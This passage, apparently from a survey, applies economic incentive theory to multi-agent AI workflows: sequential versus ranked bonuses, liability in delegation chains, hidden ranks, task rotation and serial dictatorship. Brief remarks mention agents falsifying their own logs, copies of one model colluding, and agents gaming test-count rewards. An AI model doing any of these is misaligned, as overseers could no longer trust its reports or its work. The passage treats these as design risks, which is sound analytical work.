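The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. In a sequence, each agent takes half of what would exhaust the resource at its turn, so the agents take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. With four agents, the joint yield falls to about 8.4, compared with 23 in parallel. With ten, the best possible yield is 256 times what they get in sequence and about three times what they get in parallel.

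The charge also has to change. At 3 per unit, the right charge for parallel use, agent 1 takes 4.5 units and agent 2 takes 2.25, for a joint yield of 35.4. A charge of 4 restores the efficient total, with agent 1 taking 4 units and agent 2 taking 2. A cap of 3 units each works in either order, so it is safer if the principal doesn't control the timing.

In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) studies a related problem in which agents compete for a prize. An agent that exerts effort x when the total is X wins with probability x/X, and its expected payoff is that probability minus its effort, x/X − x. The organiser decides whether agents see others' earlier efforts before choosing their own. Hinnosaar proves that more disclosure raises total effort, except that two identical agents exert the same total effort whether they act in sequence or at once.

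Hinnosaar's method is to work backwards in terms of the final total rather than each contestant's response. Take three contestants and a prize of 1:

1. Contestant 3's best choice brings the total to the square root of what it found. If the final total is X, contestants 1 and 2 must therefore have spent X² between them.
2. Contestant 2 knows this rule. Its best choice implies that contestant 1 spent 2X³ − X².
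3. Contestant 1's best choice then requires 6X² − 6X + 1 = 0, and the solution that fits is X ≈ 0.79.

If the three chose without seeing each other's effort, their total effort would be 2/3. Disclosure raises the total because each early contestant puts in more effort to discourage the later ones, who cut back by less than the increase. Earlier contestants put in more effort and earn more than later ones, but even the first earns only 0.096 here, compared with 0.111 if nobody's effort were visible. Disclosure raises total effort more in larger contests, and five contestants choosing in sequence put in more in total than 24 choosing at once.

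An organiser should therefore publish a leaderboard if it wants effort, for example from agents searching for a proof, and hide it if it regards the effort as waste, as when agents outbid one another for the same servers. The result assumes identical contestants who each choose once, know the order, and have no private information. It does not cover contests in which the highest effort always wins.

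Acting in sequence reduces contributions in Varian's model but raises effort in Hinnosaar's, because a contribution helps the other agents while effort in a contest harms them. In both models, the early agent chooses whatever makes later agents respond in its favour. It gives less to a public good so that others will give more, and it competes harder for a prize so that others will compete less. In the joint project, where efforts are complements, the early agent works because that makes the other agent work as well.

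### Teams that divide their own earnings

Holmstrom's impossibility result covers teams whose members act at the same time. Strausz (1999), in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, proves that a team acting in sequence can divide exactly what it produces and still work efficiently if agents learn what earlier agents did, even if they can't prove it to anyone else. The sharing rule makes efficient production the only equilibrium and is robust to renegotiation, sabotage, coalitions and noise.

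A made-up case illustrates how this is possible. Two agents can each produce 1.5 at a cost of 1, and an outsider can see only the total. In parallel, no division of the output gets both to work. To deter shirking, each would have to lose at least 1 when the total fell from 3 to 1.5, but there is only 1.5 to lose between them. In sequence, this rule works:

| Total output | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
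|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 1 has worked, agent 2 gains 0.5 by working. If agent 1 has shirked, agent 2 would receive nothing for working and lose 1, so it shirks. Agent 1 therefore compares 0.5 from working with 0 from shirking, and works. The sharing rule doesn't depend on who did what, but agent 2's response makes it possible to tell from the total whether agent 1 worked.

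Authorising agents one after another does not make every team affordable. In the joint project, the two bonuses must total at least 10/3, so a success worth 3 still would not cover them. A success worth 3.5 would, although it would not be enough if the agents were authorised in parallel.

Lülfesmann, in *Team Production, Sequential Investments, and Stochastic Payoffs*, finds that two parties who invest in turn can reach the efficient outcome even if the return is very uncertain. They can do so with a linear contract if their investments are complements, or if they are substitutes, with an option contract that lets one party choose later whether to trade on fixed terms.

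### The worst case in sequence

Each of these examples has a single outcome when the agents act in sequence, so they don't show how bad sequential outcomes can be in general. Paes Leme and colleagues measure this with the *sequential price of anarchy*, which compares the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium with the best possible outcome. They use it to argue that many bad equilibria are artefacts of assuming that everyone chooses simultaneously.

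In one of their games, agents choose machines and split each machine's cost with its other users. Suppose ten agents each have a private machine that costs 1, and all can use a shared machine that costs 1.1. If everyone is on a private machine, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 10. If the agents choose in sequence, the first can choose the shared machine, knowing that every later agent will then save money by joining. All ten use it, and the total cost is 1.1.

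The slides *Sequential PoA of network congestion games* (2015) describe a two-player game of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser takes a penalty of 2 and a tie gives each player a penalty of 1. Either player can instead throw a bomb, which gives both a penalty of 10. When the players move simultaneously and neither randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to throw the bomb. When they move in turn, the first player accepts a certain penalty of 2, because the bomb would give it 10.

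Bilò and others later found much weaker guarantees when agents can be indifferent between options, as *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) reports. The table gives the bounds for n agents in three games. In the scheduling game, each agent places a job on one of several machines that run it at different speeds, and the measure is the load on the busiest machine. In the consensus game, each agent picks one of two sides and receives a penalty for every agent that picks the other side.

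| Game | All at once | In sequence, without ties | In sequence, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing machine costs | n | At most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | Grows in proportion to n |
| Scheduling | No limit | At most 2ⁿ | At most 2ⁿ |
| Consensus | No limit | 1 | 3 |

Ties seem likely when agents are copies of one model and prices are round numbers. In the cost-sharing game, a principal can remove ties by adding a small random amount to each price.

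Choosing in sequence can make the worst case far worse in routing, a linear congestion game in which agents choose paths through a network. The ceiling of 5/2 no longer holds when agents choose one after another. *The Curse of Sequentiality in Routing Games* (Correa et al., 2015) shows that the ratio can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents, even when all of them have the same start and destination.

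Their proof gives the agents a wasteful master plan and a punishment for anyone who departs from it. The threat is credible only if punishing a deviator never leaves the punisher worse off, and the difficulty is designing a network where this holds. They concede that the construction is somewhat unrealistic, and Groenland and Schäfer later suggested that the construction depends on ties.

Sequence does help small groups. With two agents who share a start and destination, the worst ratio is 7/5 when they act in sequence and 8/5 when they act simultaneously. In congestion games more generally, the worst ratios for three agents are about 2.13 in sequence and 2.5 simultaneously, but with four or more agents the sequential ratio can exceed 2.5. A principal with two or three agents on such a network can therefore expect some protection from sequence, but cannot count on it with dozens.

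### What agents must see and foresee

Winter's smaller bonuses depend on agent 2 seeing what agent 1 did. If agent 2 cannot see this and agent 1's bonus is still only 4/3, agent 1 shirks even when it expects agent 2 to work, because it earns 2/3 by shirking and 1/3 by working.

Problems also arise when agent 2 can only partly see whether agent 1 has worked. Suppose agent 2 notices a neglected task with probability d and otherwise sees nothing wrong. If agent 2 works whenever it sees nothing wrong, agent 1 needs a bonus of 4/(2 + d), which is 1.6 when d is 1/2. But the equilibrium in which both agents shirk also returns whenever d is less than 1. If agent 2 is sure that agent 1 shirks, seeing nothing wrong doesn't change its belief, because it can miss a neglected task. So agent 2 shirks whatever it sees, and agent 1 has no reason to work.

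Inspecting may also take agent 2 time or tokens. If it is confident that agent 1 has worked, it has no reason to inspect, so agent 1 can safely shirk. The principal can avoid this by running the tests itself and giving agent 2 the results. In the shared-resource case, the principal should instead hide agent 1's use from agent 2. Both agents then go back to choosing 4 units, and the joint yield rises from 27 to 32.

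Early agents must also foresee how later ones will respond. An agent 1 that assumes agent 2 will work needs a bonus of 2. In the cost-sharing example, if each agent considers only what it would pay on arrival, the first compares 1 with 1.1 and takes its private machine. Every later agent does the same, and the total cost is 10 again. Paes Leme and colleagues note that short-sighted agents lose the benefit of acting in sequence. Foresight matters less in the shared-resource example, where an agent 1 that ignored agent 2 would still take 6.

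Agents often cannot foresee perfectly how others will act. Correa and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium outcome in their routing game is NP-hard even with two agents, so no known method can do it quickly on all large networks. The subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore may not reliably predict what real agents will do in long sequences on large networks. It is a more plausible prediction for two or three agents with a few options each.

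Finally, agent 2 must be willing to let the project fail. If its training or instructions make it work carefully even after agent 1 has shirked, agent 1 loses its reason to work for 4/3. The threat also does harm when agent 1 fails by accident, because agent 2 then stops working too and the chance of success is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Winter's scheme therefore suits agents that respond to incentives and rarely fail by accident.

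### Too many handoffs

So far the number of steps has been fixed, but developers usually choose how many steps a workflow has. Each handoff can lose context, add auditing work, and make it less clear who is responsible for the result. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models a regulator that sets the share of this harm that developers must bear. The developers then decide where to divide the workflow.

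Developers that bear less than the full harm divide a task into too many steps. Suppose successive splits bring benefits of 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and each split adds a handoff that does 4 units of harm. A developer that bears all the harm makes three splits, for a net benefit of 10. A developer that bears half the harm counts only 2 per handoff and makes four splits, which lowers the net benefit to 9.

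Full liability would remove the distortion, but enforcing it costs money. In Hoshino's model, the best share of liability is the one at which the gain from a little more liability equals the extra cost of enforcing it. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving the cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. These results are proved for a stylised workflow, and the size of the problem in real workflows is an open question.

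### Who pays when a chain breaks

One failure in a chain can also stop every later step. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) shows that the obvious rule, making the agent that failed first pay for everything, can be arbitrarily inefficient. In the paper's model, all agents choose in advance how much to invest in reliability, and the first failure makes every later agent fail.

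Suppose a failure by agent 1 causes a loss of 2 at its own step and a further loss of 10 at agent 2's, and that agent 2, with efficient investment, would have succeeded 60% of the time if agent 1 had. Because agent 2 might have failed anyway, agent 1's success is worth 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, and agent 1 should owe that amount if it fails. Agent 2 should bear the other 4, even though it never had a chance to do its part. If agent 1 had to pay all 12, it would spend too much on avoiding failure. In a long chain with the largest loss at the end, many early agents would overspend in this way, and their combined spending could exceed the total possible loss.

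Rewards for success raise a similar problem. *Successive Incentives* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) studies a chain of agents in which each success creates the same value and gives the next agent a chance, while the first failure ends the process. Among rules that pay out exactly the value created, splitting it equally among the successful agents produces the highest welfare. This rule can be applied without knowing how likely success is. Agents still invest less than would be ideal, because each success also creates opportunities for later agents, and the agent that succeeded doesn't receive all the value of those opportunities.

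Proposals for AI agents tend to place liability on the agent that delegates, though in practice the firm behind that agent would pay. Under *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent may pass a task only to another agent that is itself certified for that level of task. The delegating agent remains liable for violations, and its audit trail must record the handoff. A chain of agents can take on only tasks that its least-certified member is certified to do, so an unqualified agent can't work under a highly certified agent's certification.

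Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask for fresh authority. In Hoshino's terms, an agent that accepts full liability bears all the harm from later handoffs, so it has no reason to add too many handoffs.

All these rules require someone to trace a failure to its source. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that linking an outcome to the actions that caused it is hard even for one agent, and that in a group no single agent may be fully responsible. It suggests corporate law as a model, since a court can hold a firm liable without first deciding which employee was at fault. That would compensate whoever was harmed, but the firm would still need records of each step to give its own agents the right incentives.

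## Ranking agents by reward

Sequential authorisation reduces the total reward the principal must offer only if later agents can wait for earlier ones and see what they did. When agents must work simultaneously, the principal can still remove the equilibrium in which everyone shirks by ranking the agents and offering them unequal rewards. This ranking affects only rewards and gives no agent the right to act earlier or overrule another.

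### Ranked bonuses in the joint project

In the joint project, an agent needs a bonus of 4 if its partner shirks, since its effort then adds 1/4 to the chance of success, but only 2 if its partner works, since its effort then adds 1/2. The principal can use this difference as follows:

1. It publicly offers agent 1 a bonus just above 4. Agent 1 then works whatever agent 2 does.
2. It publicly offers agent 2 a bonus just above 2. Agent 2 sees agent 1's offer, infers that agent 1 will work, and works too.

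The only equilibrium is now for both agents to work, and the bonuses total 6, ignoring the tiny amounts that break ties. No cheaper pair of public bonuses achieves this. If both bonuses were below 4, it would still be an equilibrium for both agents to shirk, so one agent must get at least 4. The other won't work alongside it for less than 2. Equal bonuses would have to be 4 each, for a total of 8.

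Bonuses of 2 each cost only 4 in total, 2 less than ranked bonuses, but they still allow an equilibrium in which both agents shirk. If success is worth 20 to the principal, ranked bonuses leave it with 14 for certain. Bonuses of 2 each leave it with 16 if both agents work and 4 on average if both shirk, so ranked bonuses are better when the probability that both shirk exceeds one in six.

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter proves that when efforts are complements, the cheapest public scheme gives every agent a different bonus, even if all the agents are identical. Each agent's bonus is its cost of effort divided by how much its work raises the chance of success when only the agents ranked above it work. The ranking of identical agents is arbitrary, and a negligible difference between two agents can lead to a large difference in their rewards.

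Ensuring that every agent works becomes much more expensive as the team grows. Suppose five agents each have one task, effort costs each of them 1, and an agent that shirks still has an even chance of completing its task. The ranked bonuses are 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, or 62 in total. The top-ranked agent needs 32 because it must be willing to work even if the other four shirk, in which case its effort raises the chance of success only from 1/32 to 1/16. If the same five agents work in turn and see each other's work, they need only about 6.6 in total, so ranked bonuses are a poor substitute for working in turn when the team is large.

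### Divide and conquer

In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studies a principal that contracts separately with each agent. The paper examines what happens when the principal can't steer the agents to the equilibrium it prefers, and what happens when it must offer them all the same contracts.

Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives a small example based on Segal's setting. One can think of it as two agents deciding whether to switch to a common data format. Switching costs an agent 1 if the other also switches and 2 if it switches alone. The principal can see who has switched and pay them for it. If the principal offers each agent 1, there is an equilibrium in which both switch, but also one in which neither does. If the principal instead offers one agent 2 and the other 1, both switch for certain, at a total cost of 3. Economists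 call this "divide and conquer", because the principal pays one agent enough to switch whatever the other does, and can then pay the other less.

The method works for any number of agents, provided each is more willing to act when more of the others act. The principal lists the agents in some order and pays each one just enough to make it willing to act if everyone ahead of it acts and nobody behind it does. Halac shows that every such scheme guarantees that all the agents act, and that the cheapest of them is as cheap as any scheme with that guarantee.

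In the example, equal payments of 1.5 would also cost 3 in total. An agent that thinks the other has an even chance of switching would be just willing to switch, but both could still stay put. Ranked payments ensure that both switch for the same total. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan finds that ranked offers are optimal under a range of pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium the agents will reach, not only under the worst one. His result covers games in which a single function, scaled by a weight for each agent, captures every agent's incentives. The principal makes its offers in ascending order of those weights.

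A principal that insists on robust incentives may also divide up the work differently. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models an organisation that spreads its agents over a range of tasks. In the model, robust incentives lead the organisation to place agents closer to one another and to the principal than would otherwise be best. The organisation then supervises nearby tasks better but covers distant ones less well. Larger organisations give up less coverage.

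### Hiding the ranks

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that the principal can pay less to guarantee work if, instead of making ranks public, it tells each agent only its own bonus and the odds of each possible ranking. Identical agents then receive the same bonus, whereas Winter found that they receive different bonuses when offers are public.

Suppose the principal tosses a coin to decide whether agent 1's bonus is 4 or 2, and agent 2 knows about the toss but not its result. Agent 1 certainly works if its bonus is 4, so agent 2 knows there is at least a 1/2 chance that agent 1 works. Agent 2's own effort then adds at least 3/8 to the chance of success, the average of 1/4 and 1/2, so a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make it work. Because agent 2 is certain to work, agent 1 works even when its bonus is 2. The two bonuses together average 3 + 8/3,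 or about 5.67.

The saving comes from the shape of the formula. A bonus equals the cost of effort divided by what the effort adds, so an agent that is halfway between the two extreme beliefs needs 2.67, which is less than the average of 4 and 2. The principal therefore saves most by keeping both agents in the middle. Halac and colleagues show how to get close to this with what amounts to a set of numbered tickets:

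1. The principal secretly picks a number k at random from 1 to m. It gives ticket k to one agent and ticket k + 1 to the other, and decides at random which agent gets which.
2. Ticket 1 carries a bonus of 4, ticket m + 1 carries 2, and every other ticket carries 8/3.
3. An agent with ticket 1 works whatever its partner does. An agent with ticket 2 knows that its partner is equally likely to hold ticket 1 or ticket 3. Since a holder of ticket 1 works, 8/3 is enough for it to work too. An agent with ticket 3 can then count on ticket 2, and so on up to the highest number.

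The average total is 16/3 + 2/(3m). It is 6 when m is 1, as in the public ranking, 5.56 when m is 3, and 5.4 when m is 10, and it approaches 16/3, or about 5.33, as m grows. Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme that tells agents their own bonuses can guarantee work for less than this limit. Openly offering each agent 8/3 would cost 16/3 but would not guarantee work, because both agents shirking would still be an equilibrium. Under the ticket scheme, the small chance that a partner holds ticket 1 rules out that equilibrium.

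Hiding the bonuses saves more in larger teams. For the five agents above, the public bonuses total 62, while each hidden bonus approaches 5.16, for a total of about 25.8.

The scheme assumes that agents can follow a long chain of reasoning. An agent with ticket 10 works because it expects the agent with ticket 9 to work, which depends on the agent with ticket 8 working, and so on down to ticket 1. Real agents may lose confidence well before the end of the chain. A small m is probably better, since m = 3 already gives two-thirds of the possible saving and needs at most three steps of inference.

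Hiding ranks saves nothing in Halac's example of the data format. The payment an agent needs there falls linearly from 2 to 1 as its partner becomes more likely to switch, so an agent whose partner is equally likely to switch or not needs 1.5, exactly the average. Hiding ranks saves money in the joint project because the principal pays for an uncertain success that the agents' efforts influence.

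### What secrecy requires

A principal that hides the ranks must commit to the lottery. Once agent 2 expects agent 1 to have a good chance of a high bonus, the principal could save money by secretly giving agent 1 a low one every time. If agent 2 suspects this, the guarantee fails. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent that gets a surprising offer still believes the others got the offers it expected them to get. The principal could commit by having a trusted third party run a published program that draws the tickets.

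The agents must also be unable to prove their bonuses to one another. Halac and colleagues show that if they can, there is an equilibrium in which every agent reveals its bonus, because the others assume the worst about any agent that stays silent. The principal then does no better than with public offers. Halac and colleagues suggest this may be one reason firms forbid employees to discuss their pay. AI agents that share a file system or can read one another's instructions could easily reveal their bonuses, so the principal would have to keep each offer where only its recipient can read it. An unsupported claim about a bonus is less of a threat, because an agent could claim any bonus.

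The guarantee costs even less if agents need not know even their own bonuses. The principal can then remove the bad equilibrium for barely more than the 4 it pays when it tolerates that equilibrium. Each agent independently has a 10% chance of being "anchored", which gives it a bonus of 4 for success. Any other agent gets 20 for success if its partner is anchored and nothing otherwise. An anchored agent always works. Any other agent works because its 10% chance of a bonus of 20 is worth 2 on average, and its partner is sure to work whenever that bonus is available. The total bonus averages 4.4, and this approaches 4 as anchoring becomes rarer and the larger bonus grows.

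Halac and colleagues think this version may be unrealistic for employees, who normally know their terms. It also requires agents that care only about the average reward. As a training score it would be very noisy, which would probably slow learning. In this example, 81% of the time neither agent is anchored, and then even a successful pair gets nothing.

### When ranking is unnecessary

If efforts are substitutes, a bonus that gets an agent to work alongside the others is more than enough to get it to work alone. Bonuses large enough to make it an equilibrium for every agent to work therefore also make working each agent's dominant strategy, so the principal gains nothing by ranking the agents, openly or in secret.

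Many projects mix the two cases. Suppose three agents succeed with probability 0, 0.1, 0.8 or 1 when none, one, two or three of them work, and effort costs 1. The top-ranked agent needs a bonus of 10, because it might have to work alone and would then add only 0.1. The second can count on the first. Its effort adds 0.7 if the third agent shirks but only 0.2 if the third works, so it needs 5 rather than about 1.4. The third can count on both others, so it also needs 5. Halac and colleagues extend their method to such projects by making each bonus large enough for the agent to work even when its effort adds the least it could, given the agents it can count on. Hiding the ranks saves money here too, because each bonus then approaches 6, for a total near 18 instead of 20. It is an open question whether another scheme could ensure that everyone works in the only equilibrium for even less.

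Ranking also matters less when the principal doesn't have to pay for the rewards. A designer who gives out points in training can promise both agents 4 and make working the dominant strategy for each. But larger bonuses teach an agent to put more weight on success relative to effort, so if it can vary its effort smoothly, it may use more computing on a task than the result is worth. Finding the cheapest way to guarantee work matters mostly when the rewards are payments to outside firms.

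### Paying for the action instead of the result

The strongest objection to ranked bonuses is that the principal may not need them. They are needed in the joint project because the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. If it can see what each agent did, it can pay each agent for its own work instead.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, sets out a theorem of this kind that he and Tsvetkov published in 2000. His review compares Western work on incentives with the theory of active systems, a Soviet and later Russian tradition that Vladimir Burkov founded in 1969. In the theorem, the principal wants each agent i to take a particular action. If the agent takes it, the principal pays the action's cost, given what the other agents actually did, plus a small amount δᵢ. Otherwise, the principal pays the agent nothing. Taking the wanted action is then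 every agent's dominant strategy, and the principal pays only the agents' costs plus the small extras.

In the joint project, this means paying each agent just over 1 for working. The total is 2, a third of the ranked total, and neither agent has to guess what the other will do. Novikov calls this the decomposition of the agents' game, because it splits one game among several agents into a separate decision for each.

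The theorem is consistent with the data-format example. The principal there could see who switched but still had to pay 3, because each payment depended only on the recipient's own action. Under the Novikov–Tsvetkov scheme, the principal promises each agent 2 if it switches alone and 1 if both switch. Neither agent can lose by switching, so both do, and the principal pays only 2. To pay this lower total, the principal must be able to see every agent's action and make one agent's pay depend on what another did.

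The same idea applies to the shared resource. If the other agent uses 3 units, an agent that also uses 3 earns 18 but could earn 20.25 by using more. The principal could pay it the difference of 2.25 for its restraint. A cap of 3 units achieves the same restraint without payment, so payment is useful only if the principal can measure use but cannot limit it.

Colluding agents could undermine some of these schemes. Novikov describes work by Goubko on agents that can make side payments to one another. If each agent's pay depends on everyone's actions, as in the theorem, following the plan is a dominant strategy for every coalition and every single agent. If pay depends only on the agent's own action, a coalition may gain by departing from the plan, and preventing this can take extra payments. This could matter for several copies of one model, which may act together more easily than unrelated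 agents.

The result is weaker when the principal sees only the joint outcome of the agents' actions. If those actions fully determine the outcome and the agents' costs are independent of one another, the principal can still get the actions it wants by paying only the agents' costs. But those actions are then only a Nash equilibrium, and there may be another in which no agent does anything. In the joint project, success depends partly on luck. A shirking agent sometimes collects its bonus, so the principal has to pay at least 4 for work that costs 2.

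### What an agent's log makes observable

The objection is stronger for AI agents than for employees, because the software around an agent can record every command it runs, every file it changes and every message it sends. That software must produce the log, since an agent that can edit its own log can falsify it.

A principal can use logs to verify some of the actions it wants, such as whether an agent stayed within its quota, kept to its own files, or ran a prescribed set of tests before submitting its work. It can reward these actions directly or enforce them, so it doesn't need to rank the agents.

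Effort is often harder to judge from a log. In the joint project, working means testing a function thoroughly. A log may record 200 tests without showing whether any would catch a serious bug, and rewarding the agent for the number of tests gives it a reason to write easy ones. The number of tokens used is a fair measure of the resources the work took, but a long chain of reasoning can still be careless. The principal also needs to know how many resources the wanted action requires, which may vary from task to task.

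Paying agents based on imperfect inspections of their logs can cost less than ranked bonuses. Suppose an inspector reads each agent's log and always passes good work, but also passes a shirker with probability f. If the principal pays 1/(1 − f) for a pass, shirking saves the agent 1 in effort and loses it 1 in expected pay, so a slightly larger payment makes working the dominant strategy. The payments to the two agents total 2/(1 − f), which is less than the 5.33 for hidden ranks if f is below 5/8, and less than the 10/3 for sequence if f is below 2/5. The principal should add the cost of inspection to this total before comparing.

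### Ranks that change with performance

The schemes so far set ranks once and reward agents with money or points. *Task assignment as dynamic incentives* (Ji and Vong, 2025) considers a manager who can neither set ranks once nor give such rewards. In each period, the manager assigns an unpleasant task to one of n identical workers, but can't see whether that worker works or shirks. Working produces a good result with probability p, and shirking produces one with a lower probability q. A worker gains s by shirking and r by being left to rest. The manager can reward good work only by giving the worker less work later.

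The best rule is a rotation based on results:

1. The current worker keeps the task after a bad result.
2. After a good result, it goes to the back of the queue and rests until every other worker has had the task and produced a good result.
3. The next worker in the queue takes over.

Ji and Vong prove that if any rule can make every assigned worker exert effort, this one can. Apart from the choice of the initial order, it is the only rule with this property. Having to keep the task is the harshest punishment available. The greatest reward is a full round of rest, because another worker must work while one rests, and the others need incentives too. Comparing workers' records would only add noise, since one worker's results carry no information about another's effort.

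A numerical example shows the advantage of a strict queue. Suppose there are three workers, p is 1/2, q is 1/4, and each worker values the next period two-thirds as much as the present one. In units of r, the worker that has just finished expects an average payoff of 6/7, the one next in line 5/7, and the one with the task 3/7. The gap of 3/7 between finishing and continuing deters shirking as long as s is at most 3/14 of r, or about 21%. If the manager instead drew the next worker at random from those resting, a worker could be called back early, and the limit would be 20%. The advantage of a strict order is small here, and it vanishes as workers become more patient.

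Equal workers thus have unequal prospects at every moment, even if their past results are identical. Ji and Vong call this discriminatory, although the ranks rotate and no worker stays at the bottom permanently. When shirking is only mildly tempting, rules that treat equal workers alike can also sustain effort.

More workers strengthen the incentive, because each gets a longer rest. Activity logs and progress tracking also strengthen it, by making shirking less likely to pass as good work. In the example, halving q to 1/8 raises the limit on s from 21% to 32% of r. Ji and Vong warn that making effort more likely to succeed can backfire, since tasks then change hands faster and rests get shorter. In their equations, this can shrink the margin by which the reward exceeds what is needed, but a rotation that already motivates effort continues to do so as p rises. In the example, raising p from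 1/2 to 1 shrinks the gap between finishing and continuing from 0.43 to 0.26, but the limit on s rises from 21% to 39% of r, because effort has a much greater effect on the result.

If the task is attractive, the rule is reversed, and a worker keeps the task after a good result and loses it after a bad one. For example, if a firm runs agents for a platform and earns money on every job, the platform could motivate it by sending more jobs as long as its results are good. Neither version of the rule motivates an agent that starts each task afresh and has no stake in later ones. The reward must affect something that persists across tasks, such as the firm's income or a training score that covers many tasks.

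## Ranking agents by whose action prevails

Rank can settle conflicts as well as rewards. Each agent proposes an action, and when two proposals can't both go ahead, the higher-ranked agent's action stands. The principal must decide whether a higher-ranked agent only gets first choice or whether lower-ranked agents must also avoid harming it. In the shared resource, first choice alone gives a joint yield of 27, and adding protection from harm gives 36.

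### Serial dictatorship

Suppose several agents each need a server, and each server can take only one agent. In a *serial dictatorship*, every agent submits a ranking of the servers. A program then goes through the agents in a fixed order and gives each its highest-ranked remaining server. If agents 1 and 2 both rank server A first and server B second, agent 1 gets A and agent 2 gets B.

An agent that cares only about its own server can't gain by misreporting its ranking:

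1. The agents above it choose before it does, and its report has no effect on what they take. It therefore can't change which servers remain at its turn.
2. Its report only picks one server from those that remain. A truthful report picks the one it likes best, so no other report can do better.

This is true whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The outcome is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The top agent already has its favourite server, so any such change would have to let it keep that server. The same then applies to the next agent, which has its favourite of the remaining servers, and so on down the ranking.

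Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that serial dictatorship is the only rule under which agents always do best by reporting their preferences honestly, the names of the objects don't matter, and no agent can change another's share without changing its own. Feng and Coreno (2024), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, consider pairs of agents that submit identical rankings, as copies of one model might. The two agents must receive different objects, so any rule has to favour one of them. A rule must be a serial dictatorship if it makes honesty best, never leaves unused an object that some agent would prefer to its own, and always favours the same member of any such pair. The order could come from waiting time, urgency or a lottery held in advance.

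When agents can take several items each, the top agent might take them all. A quota for each agent prevents this. *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair* (2023) reports that, if agents always prefer more items to fewer, serial dictatorships with quotas are the only Pareto-efficient rules with Svensson's three properties.

### Agents that care what others choose

The proof fails if an agent's payoff depends on what lower-ranked agents take. Suppose two agents choose among three servers, with these values:

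| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Servers B and C share a network link. If the agents use both, agent 1, which ranks higher, loses 4 and agent 2 loses nothing. If agent 1 truthfully reports that B is worth most to it, it gets B, agent 2 takes C, and agent 1 ends up with 4. If it falsely reports that A is worth most, it gets A, agent 2 still takes C, and agent 1 ends up with 6.

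The false report isn't always better. If agent 2 preferred A to C, agent 1 would get the full 8 by asking for B. Agent 1 therefore has to predict agent 2's choice and no longer has a dominant strategy. Serial dictatorship is also inefficient here, yielding a total of 9 if agent 1 is honest and 11 if it isn't, while giving B to agent 1 and A to agent 2 would yield 12.

Similar trouble arises when agents help one another. *Keeping Your Friends Close* (Elkind and Tsang, 2020) studies villagers who choose plots of land and want to live next to their friends. An early chooser can't be sure a friend will take the plot next door, and choosing in random order performs poorly. Elkind and Tsang base the order on friendships, which in some settings restores both honesty and Pareto efficiency. Their guarantees on total welfare are good when friendship is worth a lot compared with land, but poor when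 it is worth little. Agents that exchange a lot of data and need neighbouring machines would face much the same problem.

An agent's choice can also affect the agent it chooses. *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities* (2025) gives an example in which six agents pick partners in rank order. Agent 1 picks agent 2, which likes agent 1 least. The values the agents place on their partners total 12, whereas pairing 1 with 5, 2 with 3 and 4 with 6 would give 20. The paper warns that low-ranked agents may not keep to an assignment they dislike.

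### Protecting the higher-ranked agent from harm

In the shared-resource example, giving agent 1 only the first choice has the same result as sequential authorisation. If agent 2 may instead do only what does not reduce agent 1's payoff, it must use nothing as long as agent 1 uses anything, because each unit agent 2 uses lowers the yield on all of agent 1's units. Agent 1 then earns q₁(12 − q₁), which is largest at q₁ = 6. Agent 1 earns 36, which is also the maximum joint yield, and agent 2 earns nothing.

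This is efficient because, with agent 2 excluded, agent 1 receives the whole joint yield and has no reason to overuse the resource. The exclusion also wastes nothing, since a unit yields the same whichever agent uses it. The same protection solves the problem in the server example. Agent 2 may not take C while agent 1 is on B, so it takes A and the total is 12, and agent 1 can safely ask for B without predicting anything.

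The rule is inefficient when one agent can't make full use of the resource. If each agent can handle at most 2 units, agent 1 takes 2 and earns 20 while agent 2 does nothing. Under parallel authorisation, both would take 2 and earn a total of 32.

The rule is also inefficient when the lower-ranked agent has a skill that the other lacks. Suppose agent 2 could use one unit to finish a separate task worth 20. If agent 1 used 5 units and agent 2 used 1, agent 1 would earn 30 and the total would be 50. The rule forbids this because it would lower agent 1's payoff by 6, and any harm to the higher-ranked agent is decisive, however small compared with the lower-ranked agent's gain.

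The division is also very unequal, with 36 for the first-ranked agent and 0 for the second, whereas parallel authorisation gives each agent 16. A firm whose agent always ranks second has no reason to take part. The principal can draw the ranking at random for each job, or rotate it, so that each agent earns 18 on average.

Finally, the principal has to know what harms agent 1. This is obvious in the shared resource example, but elsewhere agent 1 could exaggerate the harm to keep others away, so the principal must measure it or pay for truthful reports. Ranking the agents this way doesn't help with the joint project, because each can work or shirk whatever the other does. Giving agent 1 the right to overrule agent 2 won't make agent 2 test more thoroughly.

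### Planning paths for robots

Warehouse robots provide the most developed use of rank to settle conflicts. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell or swap cells. *Prioritised planning*, which Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez introduced in the 1980s, finds paths as follows:

1. Plan the quickest path for the top-ranked robot, ignoring the other robots.
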